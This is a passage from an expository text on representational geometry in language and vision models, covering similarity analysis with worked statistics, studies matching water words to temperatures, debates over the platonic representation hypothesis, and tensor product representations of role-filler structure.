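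Representational similarity analysis, which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced to neuroscience in 2008, quantifies this idea. Suppose we want to know whether a model arranges "icy", "cool", "warm" and "boiling" water like the temperatures 1, 15, 35 and 100 °C. For each of the six pairs, we record the distance in the model and the difference in temperature, then rank each set from smallest to largest. The model's distances in this example are invented.

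| Pair | Degrees apart | Rank | Distance in the model | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icy, cool | 14 | 1 | 0.12 | 2 |
| Cool, warm | 20 | 2 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Icy, warm | 34 | 3 | 0.25 | 3 |
| Warm, boiling | 65 | 4 | 0.38 | 4 |
| Cool, boiling | 85 | 5 | 0.41 | 5 |
| Icy, boiling | 99 | 6 | 0.52 | 6 |

Spearman's rank correlation compares the two columns of ranks. With $n$ pairs and a difference of $d_i$ between the two ranks of pair $i$, it is

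$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times 2}{6\times 35}=0.94$$

A value of 1 would mean that the two orders are identical. The usual significance tests can't be used to judge whether 0.94 could easily arise by chance, because the six distances aren't independent, since moving "boiling" changes three of them at once. A permutation test instead shuffles the labels on one set of items, so that "icy" might be paired with 35 °C, and recalculates the correlation. Only the correct pairing out of the 24 possible reaches 0.94, so the probability of a correlation this high by chance is 1 in 24, or $p=0.042$. This is the smallest value that a permutation test on four items can give.

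The correlation averages zero over all 24 pairings, but four of the wrong pairings still reach 0.77. All four keep "boiling" paired with 100 °C and mix up the rest. A single item far from the others can therefore produce most of a high correlation.

### Colour words and seen colours

Colour is a convenient test case because psychologists have already measured how different colours look from one another to people. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) located 18 English colour terms in CIELAB, a colour space in which distance corresponds to perceived difference. They placed each term at the average position of the colour samples that people had given that name. To represent each term in the model, they averaged its vectors over many sentences, some from the web and some from templates such as "the skirt is red".

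They compared the two tables with Kendall's $\tau$, another rank correlation. In its best layer, BERT scored 0.26 with web sentences and 0.24 with templates, and a similar model, ELECTRA, scored 0.25 and 0.23. Ignoring ties, a $\tau$ of 0.24 means the two tables put a pair of distances in the same order 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers shuffled the colours, the correlations were no longer significant.

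These models learned only from text, so text must contain some trace of how colours look. FastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, scored 0.23. BERT's average over all layers was lower, at 0.19 to 0.20, and a table of how often each colour term occurs near other words scored up to 0.17. Abdou and colleagues conclude that large-scale pretraining captures the colour space markedly better than simple word statistics, but on this measure the advantage of BERT and ELECTRA over fastText is tiny.

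### Perception across the layers

Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, extended the comparison to pitch, taste and emotion. They tested Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-3-4B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B. They gave each model short prompts, such as "The description of the color given as #9B081A", and took the vector at the last token in every layer. They then used Spearman's correlation to compare the cosine distances between these vectors with human data.

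They also drew each table as a two-dimensional map, placing the items so that the distances between them were close to those in the table, and measured how well the model's map fitted the human one after rotation. This score penalizes a rough match less than the correlation between individual distances does. For taste, the map fitted well, although the correlation was lower than in the other domains.

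In most cases the match was weak in early layers, strongest in the middle and weaker again towards the end. Taste peaked first, followed by pitch, colour and emotion. For colour, three of the models showed this rise and fall, while in Qwen the match recovered briefly in later layers before declining again. The match for emotion stayed comparatively stable after its peak, so it hardly fits the word "transiently" in the paper's title.

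Singh and Chopra suggest that late layers become more specialised for the task. This is plausible because the last layers have to support the choice of the next token, and two similar colours may call for different continuations. A method from *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) could test this. It compares the vectors of models trained on toy languages with two ideal tables, one in which only the meaning classes matter and one in which all inputs with different correct outputs are equally far apart. If Singh and Chopra are right, the match with the second table should grow as the match with the first declines.

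The results of the study of perception may also reflect how its inputs were written. A colour code such as #9B081A already lists the amounts of red, green and blue, so colours with similar codes tend to look alike. The prompts gave musical tones as frequencies in hertz, and the models arranged them along a smooth arc, as expected if they had only put the numbers in order. People also hear notes an octave apart as related, which an arc alone doesn't capture.

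Singh and Chopra measured the stability of their scores by resampling the items 1,000 times, which is a different check from a permutation test. Resampling can pick the same item twice. That pair then has a distance of zero in both tables, which raises the correlation unless one leaves the pair out.

People's similarity judgements don't always behave like distances. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites Amos Tversky's 1977 objection that these judgements depend on context and can be asymmetric. People may find A more like B than B is like A, whereas the distance between two vectors is the same in both directions. Robert Nosofsky later showed that distances can still predict people's judgements well if the dimensions get different weights in different contexts. A single table of colour similarities therefore applies only under one set of conditions.

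### Water and temperature

Cowley and colleagues looked for a match between two distant sets of concepts inside one model, with no comparison to people. Their main model was Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model with 26 layers. They gave each concept a vector by averaging the model's activations over texts that expressed it, subtracting the average over texts that didn't, and scaling the result to length 1. The texts about water contained no temperatures written in digits, and the texts about temperatures didn't mention water.

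The 18 water words belong to three "ladders", and the researchers assigned each word a temperature in degrees Celsius:

- **Phases:** ice (−10), slush (1), dew (10), fog (10), puddle (12), steam (105)
- **Precipitation:** hail (−5), snow (−5), frost (−3), sleet (0), rain (10), steam (105)
- **Water described as:** icy (1), cold (8), cool (15), room-temperature (21), warm (35), hot (55), boiling (100)

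Instead of comparing the vectors themselves, they compared differences between them, which they call moves. The move from icy to boiling water is

$$m_{\text{icy}\to\text{boiling}}=v_{\text{boiling}}-v_{\text{icy}}$$

and its counterpart is the move from 1 °C to 100 °C. Subtraction removes whatever the two concepts have in common, such as being about water. The three ladders give 49 moves from colder to warmer. For each domain, the researchers calculated the cosine distance between every pair of moves, 1,176 in all, and then correlated the ranks in the two tables.

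At layer 10 the correlation was 0.62, compared with an average of 0.31 when words were paired with temperatures at random. None of the 5,000 shuffles reached 0.62 ($p\le 0.0002$). But the matching moves pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine of 0.07.

| Layer | Correlation of the two tables | Chance average | Cosine of matching moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.34 | −0.01 |
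| 5 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| 15 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.07 |

The Fahrenheit results were nearly the same (0.62 at layer 10, $p=0.001$). They are a useful check on whether the Celsius match came partly from the minus sign, because four of the frozen-water words have negative temperatures in Celsius, while all the temperatures are positive in Fahrenheit. The match was also above chance at all nine depths tested in two larger models, OLMo-3.1-32B and Qwen3-32B.

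In a learned dictionary for Gemma, "boiling water" and "100 °C" shared none of their 20 strongest features, so a researcher who relied on the dictionary would have missed the connection between them.

The high chance level comes from the use of moves. Take three vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another. Two moves that start from the same one have a cosine of

$$\frac{(v_b-v_a)\cdot(v_c-v_a)}{\|v_b-v_a\|\,\|v_c-v_a\|}=\frac{1}{\sqrt2\,\sqrt2}=0.5$$

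whatever the vectors stand for, while moves with no endpoint in common have a cosine of zero. Two sets of four vectors at right angles, with no order in either, would therefore have identical tables of moves and a perfect correlation. The permutation test catches this, because every shuffled pairing would be perfect too. A correlation between moves means nothing without that comparison.

### Metaphors and professions

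Cowley and colleagues then applied the method to three familiar metaphors. They paired words for size with words for importance ("tiny" with "negligible"), words for war with words for argument ("attack" with "criticise"), and words for food with words for ideas ("digest" with "comprehend"). The training texts used every word literally. They also compared five professions, each with the same six roles. For example, the doctor, patient and clinic corresponded to the lawyer, client and law firm.

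In Gemma, the tables for all three metaphors agreed better than chance at all four layers tested. Among the ten pairs of professions, only medicine with dentistry and law with teaching did. Law and real estate had a correlation of 0.81, but nearly half of the random pairings did at least as well ($p=0.47$). With ten comparisons, one or two results below 0.05 would not be very surprising, though the one for medicine and dentistry ($p=0.003$) is fairly strong.

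Comparing the directions of matching moves gives a different result. The table shows the average cosine between matching moves at each layer and, in brackets, the level that only 5% of random pairings exceeded.

| | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 15 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and importance | 0.23 (0.11) | 0.23 (0.12) | 0.25 (0.12) | 0.18 (0.09) |
| War and argument | 0.14 (0.07) | 0.12 (0.08) | 0.08 (0.08) | 0.07 (0.06) |
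| Food and ideas | 0.14 (0.06) | 0.11 (0.07) | 0.12 (0.07) | 0.10 (0.06) |
| Professions (average) | 0.33 (0.18) | 0.36 (0.20) | 0.38 (0.21) | 0.35 (0.20) |

Every cosine is above its chance level, though only barely for war and argument in the later layers. At layer 10, the cosine for each of the ten pairs of professions is also above chance individually. Each case therefore shows some shared direction, and for the professions it is much clearer than the shared arrangement. If each vector were the sum of one vector for the role and one for the profession, "doctor" minus "patient" would equal "lawyer" minus "client", and the cosine would be 1. The professions are therefore better evidence of weak additive structure than of purely relational structure.

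Cowley and colleagues suggest that the professions fail the arrangement test because they are too close together. Vectors for different professions are almost as similar (average cosine 0.70–0.78) as vectors for the same profession (0.84–0.87), so other similarities may hide the analogy.

The evidence is also stronger for some of the three metaphors than for others. War and argument still matched at every layer after the researchers dropped the 30% of pairs whose vectors worked worst at steering the model's output towards the concept. The match between food and ideas was no longer significant at layer 10 after they dropped just one pair, "swallow" and "accept". Food and ideas also matched better than chance at only two of four depths in OLMo and three of four in Qwen. When the researchers compared the concept vectors directly instead of their differences, the match for size and importance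 remained, but the other two metaphors in Gemma no longer matched better than chance at any layer.

### What a match can and cannot rule out

The researchers had to decide which items to pair, because Newman's objection applies to any structure found by choosing the relations afterwards. But a permutation test only compares the chosen pairing with random ones. In the four-item example, pairings that kept "boiling" in place and scrambled the rest still reached 0.77. Scrambled pairings of the 18 words could also score high if the model only separated frozen things, liquids and very hot things. A stricter test would shuffle words only within such groups. If the real pairing still scored higher than the shuffled ones, the match would have to reflect finer differences in temperature.

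The match between food words and idea words could also come from part of speech. Most pairs share one, such as "cook" and "devise", "recipe" and "method", or "stale" and "unoriginal", while random pairings mix verbs with nouns and adjectives, which a language model certainly distinguishes. The size and importance words are all adjectives, but both lists run from little to much, which could also explain their match. Comparing size words with temperature words, or with any other ordered scale, would show whether the match is specific to the metaphor.

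The match was already 0.56 at layer 0, compared with a peak of 0.65, so the network needs very little processing to produce most of it. As with fastText and colour, much of the pattern may come from which words appear together in texts. A passage about snow, for example, is likely to mention coats and winter even if it states no temperature. The pattern is still real, and a distributional theory of meaning predicts it, but this explanation weakens the claim that the model arranges distant domains alike in order to compare them.

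### Shared pattern without a shared direction

Cowley and colleagues present their result as extending the linear representation hypothesis from single directions to how directions are arranged. The result may also be evidence against the hypothesis, depending on which of the hypothesis's claims is being considered.

The low cosine between water moves and Celsius moves counts against the claim that a change in one concept always adds the same vector. If warming always added the same vector, the two kinds of move should have a large component in common. Differences unrelated to temperature would lower the cosine, but we can roughly allow for these by using the average cosine within each domain, which is 0.16 between two water moves and 0.24 between two Celsius moves. If one warming direction produced both figures, the cosine between water moves and Celsius moves should be about $\sqrt{0.16\times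 0.24}=0.20$, but the measured value is 0.07. So the two domains don't use the same warming direction, although they may be more related than "nearly orthogonal" suggests.

The result is compatible with the claim that a weighted sum can read out a property. Suppose warming moves water vectors along (1, 0) and Celsius vectors along (0, 1). These directions are at right angles, but adding a vector's two entries gives the temperature in both domains. The result is equally compatible with the claim that a vector is a sum of feature directions, because that claim doesn't specify how the directions are arranged. Neither claim implies a shared pattern, so finding one provides additional information.

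Curved arrangements are harder to reconcile with single directions. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The vectors for the seven answers lie on a loop at layer 28, and so do the model's output probabilities, because the model gives most of its remaining probability to neighbouring days. Distances along the two loops correlated at 0.99. For ages, which lie on an open curve, the correlation was above 0.99 for distances along the curve but only 0.36 for straight-line distances between the vectors.

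### Changing the pattern

All the matches so far are correlations. Only an intervention can show whether later layers use the arrangement, as is also true of a property that a probe can read.

In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) used the similarities among vectors in one model to predict how context shifts the vectors for other words in a second model. The predictions failed when they scrambled the similarities. However, they scrambled them only in their prediction formula, without changing either model's internal state, and they didn't measure what the models wrote.

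Wurgaft and colleagues replaced Llama's vector for one day with a series of vectors leading to another day, either along the loop or straight across it. The most probable answer passed through the days in order along the loop, but jumped between days that aren't neighbours on the straight path. The outputs also strayed further from the model's normal ones on the straight path, which scored 0.93 on a measure of this deviation, compared with 0.34 for the loop. This is good evidence that a vector's place on the loop affects the answer, though the result is less surprising because layer 28 is close to the output in a 32-layer model. The intervention also moves one vector through the existing pattern without changing the pattern itself.

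In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) gave six language and vision-language models the same texts or pictures with two different prompts, such as "Are there people?" and "How many people?". They fitted maps from the vectors under the first prompt to those under the second, then inserted the mapped vector for a new picture or text at one layer. Some maps could only shift, rotate or uniformly rescale the whole set of vectors, which preserves the pattern of distances between them. Others, called affine maps, could also stretch and mix dimensions, which changes that pattern.

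The maps that preserved the similarity pattern already made the models behave more as they would under the second prompt. Affine maps were the first to nearly reproduce the second prompt's pattern, and they brought behaviour correspondingly closer. This suggests that the changed pattern matters. However, affine maps also have far more freedom and land closer to the target vectors in every respect, so greater overall accuracy might explain the further improvement.

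The first part of the result is a problem for a strict relational view, on which the pattern among the vectors at one layer fixes their content. If that were right, rotating and shifting all the vectors together should make no difference. It does, because the later layers have fixed parameters and respond to each vector's position. A defender of the view would have to include the vectors' relations to those later layers as part of the pattern.

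Researchers can also change the similarity pattern by training. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) describes AligNet, a vision model retrained to match human judgements of similarity. On 200 pairs of images chosen because AligNet and an unaligned version disagreed most, AligNet's similarities had a correlation of 0.64 with people's ratings and the unaligned version's had a correlation of −0.12, which confirms that the pattern changed. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* cites several studies that used such retraining to try to improve performance on practical tasks, including learning from few examples. But retraining changes many parameters at once, so the new pattern may not be the only cause of an improvement.

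*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) describes an experiment with the right design. The researchers turned off the usual next-token training and trained a model only to make certain differences between its vectors parallel. They measured its accuracy on inference problems separately. Because the model got no practice at giving correct answers, a gain in accuracy would be hard to explain without the new geometry. A second model, trained just as strongly toward a different arrangement of vectors, would also be needed to rule out side effects of the training.

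No one seems to have done anything similar for the match between water and temperature, and Cowley and colleagues leave open whether the model uses it. They point to one case where a model does use such a match. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* that attention heads in a counting task line up two distant curves before comparing them. If the same is true of temperature, disturbing the arrangement of the water vectors while keeping each word recognisable should make the model worse at matching "warm water" to a number of degrees, but it should still be able to answer questions about water alone.

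## Similarity patterns across models

If a vector gets its content from its place among other vectors, two models' vectors for "cat" have the same content only to the extent that their similarity patterns match. Researchers have to compare these patterns rather than the coordinates, because coordinates differ between training runs and two models' vectors may have different numbers of dimensions. The hardest test compares a language model trained only on text with a vision model trained only on images.

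### The platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) claimed that neural networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only shadows on a wall. Pictures and texts are like the shadows, and the claim is that better models recover more of the world that produced them.

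To compare a vision model with a language model, the researchers used pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The vision model turns each picture into a vector, and the language model does the same for each caption. For every item, they found its $k$ nearest neighbours in each model and counted how many were the same:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{|A_1\cap B_1|+\cdots+|A_n\cap B_n|}{nk}$$

Here $n$ is the number of items, and $A_i$ and $B_i$ are the sets of item $i$'s nearest neighbours in the two models. With 1,024 items and $k=10$, the score would be about 0.01 for two unrelated models and 1 for two models with identical neighbours.

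Language models that predicted web text better overlapped more with vision models. But the overlap reached only 0.16, so a picture and its caption shared fewer than two of their ten neighbours on average. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference. They also compared 78 vision models with one another and found that those that did well on a range of visual tasks arranged photographs more similarly than weaker ones did.

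Their explanation extends the distributional hypothesis from words to events. Suppose a model learns which events tend to occur close together. Under certain assumptions, the best vectors satisfy

$$f(a)\cdot f(b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}+c$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that $a$ and $b$ occur together and $c$ is a constant. If every event has exactly one picture and one description, these probabilities are the same for pictures and texts, so both kinds of model end up with the same table of similarities.

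Real pictures and captions don't contain exactly the same information. Huh and colleagues note that a picture can hardly express "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that words may not capture what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse. They suggest that the models can match only to the extent that their two sources share information. In a preliminary test, the models matched more closely when the captions were more detailed.

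### Scores that rise by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. One reason is that their vectors have more entries. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular measure, compares two whole tables of similarities, and its chance level rises with the number of entries per vector. For two unrelated sets of $n$ random vectors with $d$ entries each, CKA is roughly $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 vectors in each set, that is 0.5 for vectors of 1,024 entries and 0.8 for vectors of 4,096. Vectors from real models vary mostly along fewer than $d$ directions, which makes the effect smaller. The chance level of neighbour overlap, with $k$ neighbours per item, is $k/(n-1)$ regardless of the number of entries.

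Depth also raises the reported scores. Researchers usually don't know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the highest score. A vision model with 24 layers and a language model with 32 have 768 pairs of layers, and the highest of 768 chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of 100.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues run a permutation test on the best score itself. They shuffle the captions in the same way at every layer, compare all pairs of layers again and keep the best score. If $\tau$ is the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed and $T$ is the real score, the calibrated score is

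$$T_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{T-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

For example, a raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, while a perfect score remains 1.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for a measure based on the best rotation between the two sets of vectors fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA sensitive only to short distances showed no match after calibration. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart the items are or on their overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

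The correction mainly removes evidence that the overall arrangements become more alike as models improve. The CKA similarity between two models could still be above chance even if it doesn't increase, and a correlation of 0.45 is weaker than 0.86 but not zero.

### Which items are close, and how close

CKA uses numerical similarities among all items, while neighbour overlap uses only which items are nearest, so the two measures differ in both scale and their use of numbers. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger's comparison therefore can't show whether scale or the use of numbers explains its result. The paper separates the two by measuring both kinds of agreement at both scales.

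Their global measure uses a minimum spanning tree, the set of $n-1$ links that joins all the items with the smallest total length. (The structural probe turns word distances into a parse tree in the same way.) The score is the proportion of links that two models' trees have in common. To bring in distances, they give each shared neighbour or link a weight:

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_X-\log D_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

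$D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the two models' distances after rescaling, and $\tau$ now sets how much disagreement to tolerate. If a link is 10% longer in one model, it counts as 0.91 when $\tau=1$, 0.39 when $\tau=0.1$, and almost nothing when $\tau=0.01$.

You and colleagues compared 12 language models with 17 vision models on 1,024 Wikipedia items, using the same calibration as Gröger. All 204 language-vision pairs matched above chance on both neighbours and tree links, and both kinds of match generally grew with model size. The table gives the average score as a percentage of the score without distances.

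| Tolerance $\tau$ | Neighbours | Tree links |
|---|---|---|
| Distances ignored | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Requiring distances to agree more closely also weakened the tendency of larger models to match better, at both scales. You et al. agree with Gröger that distances match less well than neighbours, but they deny that the shared structure is only local. The two scales differed clearly only under the strictest requirements. At $\tau=0.0001$, 89.7% of pairs still matched above chance on neighbours, compared with 40.2% on tree links.

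However, the tree is less global than this suggests. It always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, so these links make up at least half of the tree. This helps explain why the two measures agree so closely across model pairs (rank correlation 0.968). Scoring only the remaining links would be a better test of global structure.

The falling percentages are also hard to interpret, because a smaller $\tau$ lowers the score for any given mismatch, as You and colleagues acknowledge. The figures in the table are about what we would expect if the shared distances typically differed by 15–20%, which doesn't seem like a large disagreement. The weakening trend with model size is better evidence that distances don't converge in the same way.

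### How fine the agreement is

An item's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 may not be very similar to it. A picture of a car may have other vehicles as neighbours because the collection contains nothing closer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) therefore looked for neighbours in much larger collections. With 15 million items, the overlap between a vision model's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept overlaps of 0.35–0.62 in the large collections.

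When the researchers kept $k$ at 1% of the collection as it grew, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable. The models therefore agree on broad categories but not on the closest matches within them. For example, the vision model might pick a car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car. This also limits what Gröger and You's results show, because their "local" neighbourhoods cover about 1% of a small collection.

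On ImageNet, a set of photographs sorted into object classes, more detailed captions improved agreement between vision and language models, but the improvement levelled off at captions of 100–250 words. The rank correlation between vision and language distances was only 51–58% of the correlation between two vision models. Among pictures of the same class, the figure was 77–85%, so agreement doesn't simply decline as the distinctions get finer.

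Koepke and colleagues also found that among newer language models, higher scores on reasoning tests no longer go with a closer match to vision models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, trace this partly to Wikipedia's short, noisy captions. They compared 21 language models' accuracy on a general-knowledge test with the models' overlap with a vision model. The correlation was 0.46 when they used the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 when they used detailed descriptions written by people. It was still 0.59 after another model cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length. Accuracy on mathematics problems did not correlate significantly with overlap.

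With good captions, the overlap between vision and language models rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. These tests again used 1,024 items and ten neighbours, so they support the trend for broad categories but do not resolve the objection about finer detail.

### People arranging scenes and captions

Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2025), in *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, ran a comparable test on people. Sixty-three participants arranged 100 photographs on a screen, putting similar ones close together. At least a week before or after, they did the same with one-sentence captions of the photographs. When averaged over participants, the distances between photographs and the distances between their captions had a rank correlation of 0.781. Comparing individuals' picture arrangements with individuals'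 caption arrangements gave an average correlation of only 0.161.

Most of that difference probably comes from noise and personal taste. Applying the usual formula for the correlation of averages to the two figures gives an expected correlation of only about 0.19 between two people's arrangements of the same kind of item. Switching from pictures to captions therefore seems to reduce agreement only slightly.

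The match also appeared in first sessions, before anyone had seen both the pictures and the captions, so it did not depend on participants remembering the pictures when they arranged the captions. The caption arrangements predicted eight other people's brain responses to the photographs almost as well as the picture arrangements did, with peak correlations of 0.353 and 0.363, respectively.

However, someone who reads "a dog on a beach" has seen dogs and beaches and can imagine the scene. The study therefore compares how one kind of mind responds to two kinds of input, whereas the model comparison tests whether two separately trained systems agree. The photographs varied widely, so broad categories such as people, animals and buildings could account for much of the human match too.

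### What a shared pattern represents

Even a perfect match might not show what the vectors represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, base this objection on Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose dogs activate a state in a network, but so do horses in poor light. The state might represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "dog or badly lit horse" and always be right. If a second network responds in the same way, the two similarity patterns match under either interpretation. Landau and Keren argue that what a state represents depends on its function and on how later parts of the system use it.

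This is a strong objection to the claim that models are converging on reality itself. It matters less to a follower of Saussure, for whom a word's value doesn't depend on its connection to things in the world. But if relations alone fix content, the pattern of similarities should be enough to work out which vector goes with which caption. The tests above don't show that it is, because the researchers supplied the pairing. Koepke and colleagues note that attempts to match pictures and words without given pairs have worked only in restricted settings, such as image collections with 100 classes.

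Comparing how models use their vectors goes some way towards meeting the objection. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, gave each word $t$ the direction in which a small change at layer $\ell$ most increases the model's tendency to produce that word:

$$v_t=J_\ell^\top u_t$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ describes how the final layer responds on average to small changes at layer $\ell$, and $u_t$ is the vector that the model uses to score $t$ as an output. Across 23 language models from five families, the patterns of these directions had an average CKA of 0.78 in late layers, compared with 0.002 when the words were shuffled. Murphy and Brostow used a version of CKA that corrects for chance and compared layers at the same relative depth, so neither width nor a search for the best layers explains the result. But the output vectors $u_t$ alone had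 a CKA of 0.64.

They then fitted a rotation between two models on some words and used it to transfer the directions for other words. Between language models, the rotated directions kept 92% of the steering effect of an unrestricted linear map. In one test, they rotated the step from "dog" to "elephant" in Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained only on text, into a vision–language model. Adding it to that model's vectors for a photograph of a dog changed the model's answer from "dog" to "elephant".

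A rotation also worked for image classifiers trained without text, even on classes that weren't used to fit it. This makes it less likely that the match arose only because the vision–language model was trained on pictures paired with text. A rotation preserves distances as well as neighbours, so this is evidence that models share more of their geometry than Gröger's conclusion suggests. The two results don't directly conflict, because Murphy and Brostow compared directions for single words and classes, while Gröger compared vectors for whole pictures and captions.

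### Matching patterns and composition

These studies are good evidence that much of a model's broad similarity pattern is not an accident of one training run. On a relational theory, different models can share content only if this is true. But the studies don't show whether either model builds its vectors from parts, because the measures treat each picture or caption as a single point.

For example, a model that adds up word vectors matches a rotated copy of itself perfectly on every measure, yet both models give "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same vector. A model that stores an unrelated vector for every sentence would also match its rotated copy perfectly. Conversely, two models can both follow an exact additive rule and still give the same item different neighbours, as in the stretched arrangement of the four coloured shapes. Huh and colleagues' explanation of convergence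 doesn't require parts either, since it depends only on how often whole events occur together.

The test would be more relevant to composition if the collection contained many pairs such as a dog chasing a cat and a cat chasing a dog. A high overlap could then require both models to distinguish who was chasing whom. Agreement on broad categories doesn't require this, because both scenes are about cats, dogs and chasing. But even a high overlap on such pairs wouldn't show whether the models used one operation for every subject and object or learned each scene separately.

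## Replacing a network's representations with role-filler structures

To test whether a network uses the same operation for every subject and object, researchers need to specify that operation. The best-developed proposal is the tensor product representation, which Paul Smolensky introduced in the late 1980s and used in his reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn. It provides a formula for the vector of a whole sentence. Researchers can replace the network's own vector with the one the formula gives and check whether the network still produces the right output.

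### Multiplying fillers by roles

In cognitive science, the binding problem is how a network records which thing goes with which position or property. A tensor product representation does this by assigning a vector to each filler (such as "cat") and each role (such as subject). Multiplying every entry of the filler's vector by every entry of its role's vector gives a matrix for the pair, and the sum of these matrices represents the whole structure.

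Suppose "cat" is (1, 2), "dog" is (3, 1), subject is (1, 0) and object is (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, a sentence in which a cat chases a dog becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

If the dog chases the cat, the total is

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

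The plain sum of the two word vectors is (4, 3) in both cases.

Multiplying the matrix by a role's unbinding vector gives back that role's filler. The unbinding vector has a dot product of 1 with that role's vector and 0 with every other role's vector. For the subject, the unbinding vector is (1, 0), and multiplying the first matrix by it gives (1, 2), the vector for "cat".

With these roles, the matrix just stores the two fillers side by side, one in each column. But the roles can also overlap. If the object's vector is (1, 1) instead, the columns of the first sentence's matrix are (4, 3) and (3, 1), so neither column is "cat". The unbinding vector for the subject is now (1, −1), and it still recovers the right filler:

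$$\begin{pmatrix}4&3\\3&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}$$

This works if and only if no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. If the subject and object had the same role vector, the matrix would depend only on the sum of their fillers, and word order would be lost again.

A network holds vectors, not matrices, and it may stretch or rotate the whole arrangement. Researchers therefore write the matrix out as a single list of numbers and apply a linear map:

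$$h=W\,\text{vec}\Big(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\Big)+b$$

Here $f_i\otimes r_i$ is the matrix for the $i$th pair, "vec" turns the total into a list, and $W$ and $b$ convert it to the network's coordinates. Since each role's vector is fixed, the role amounts to a matrix that acts on whichever filler occupies it:

$$h=M_{\text{subj}}f_{\text{cats}}+M_{\text{verb}}f_{\text{chase}}+M_{\text{obj}}f_{\text{dogs}}+b$$

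Andreas fitted a rule of the same form to pairs of coloured shapes. The result is still a sum of directions, as the linear representation hypothesis requires, with one direction for "cats as subject" and another for "cats as object". The additional claim is that both directions come from a single vector for "cats"; otherwise, the representation is only a list of separate pairs.

The untransformed version also determines how similar two representations are. Their dot product is a sum over every combination of one role-filler pair from each representation, where each term is the similarity of the two fillers multiplied by the similarity of the two roles. With the original roles, the cosine between the two sentences about the cat and the dog is 0.67, while their plain sums have a cosine of 1. An explicit compositional code therefore has a relational pattern too. However, $W$ can change distances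 by stretching the space, so a good fit for the transformed version doesn't show whether the network's representations have that pattern.

### Fitting the formula to a network

Nobody designs ordinary networks to work this way. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether they nevertheless learn such representations, using a method called DISCOVER. Their simplest case is a recurrent network that reverses lists of up to six letters, so that Q M Z becomes Z M Q. One half of the network, the encoder, turns the list into a vector of 64 numbers. The other half, the decoder, writes the output from that vector alone. DISCOVER then has three steps:

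1. Choose a role scheme, which is a rule for assigning a role to each letter.
2. Find the filler vectors, role vectors, $W$ and $b$ that bring the formula's vectors as close as possible to the encoder's.
3. Give the decoder the formula's vectors for new lists and count how often the entire output is correct.

The researchers compared five role schemes, shown here for the list Q M Z C.

| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C |
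|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
| Right to left | 4th from the end | 3rd from the end | 2nd from the end | last |
| Two-way | 0 before, 3 after | 1 before, 2 after | 2 before, 1 after | 3 before, 0 after |
| Neighbours | start and M | Q and Z | M and C | Z and end |
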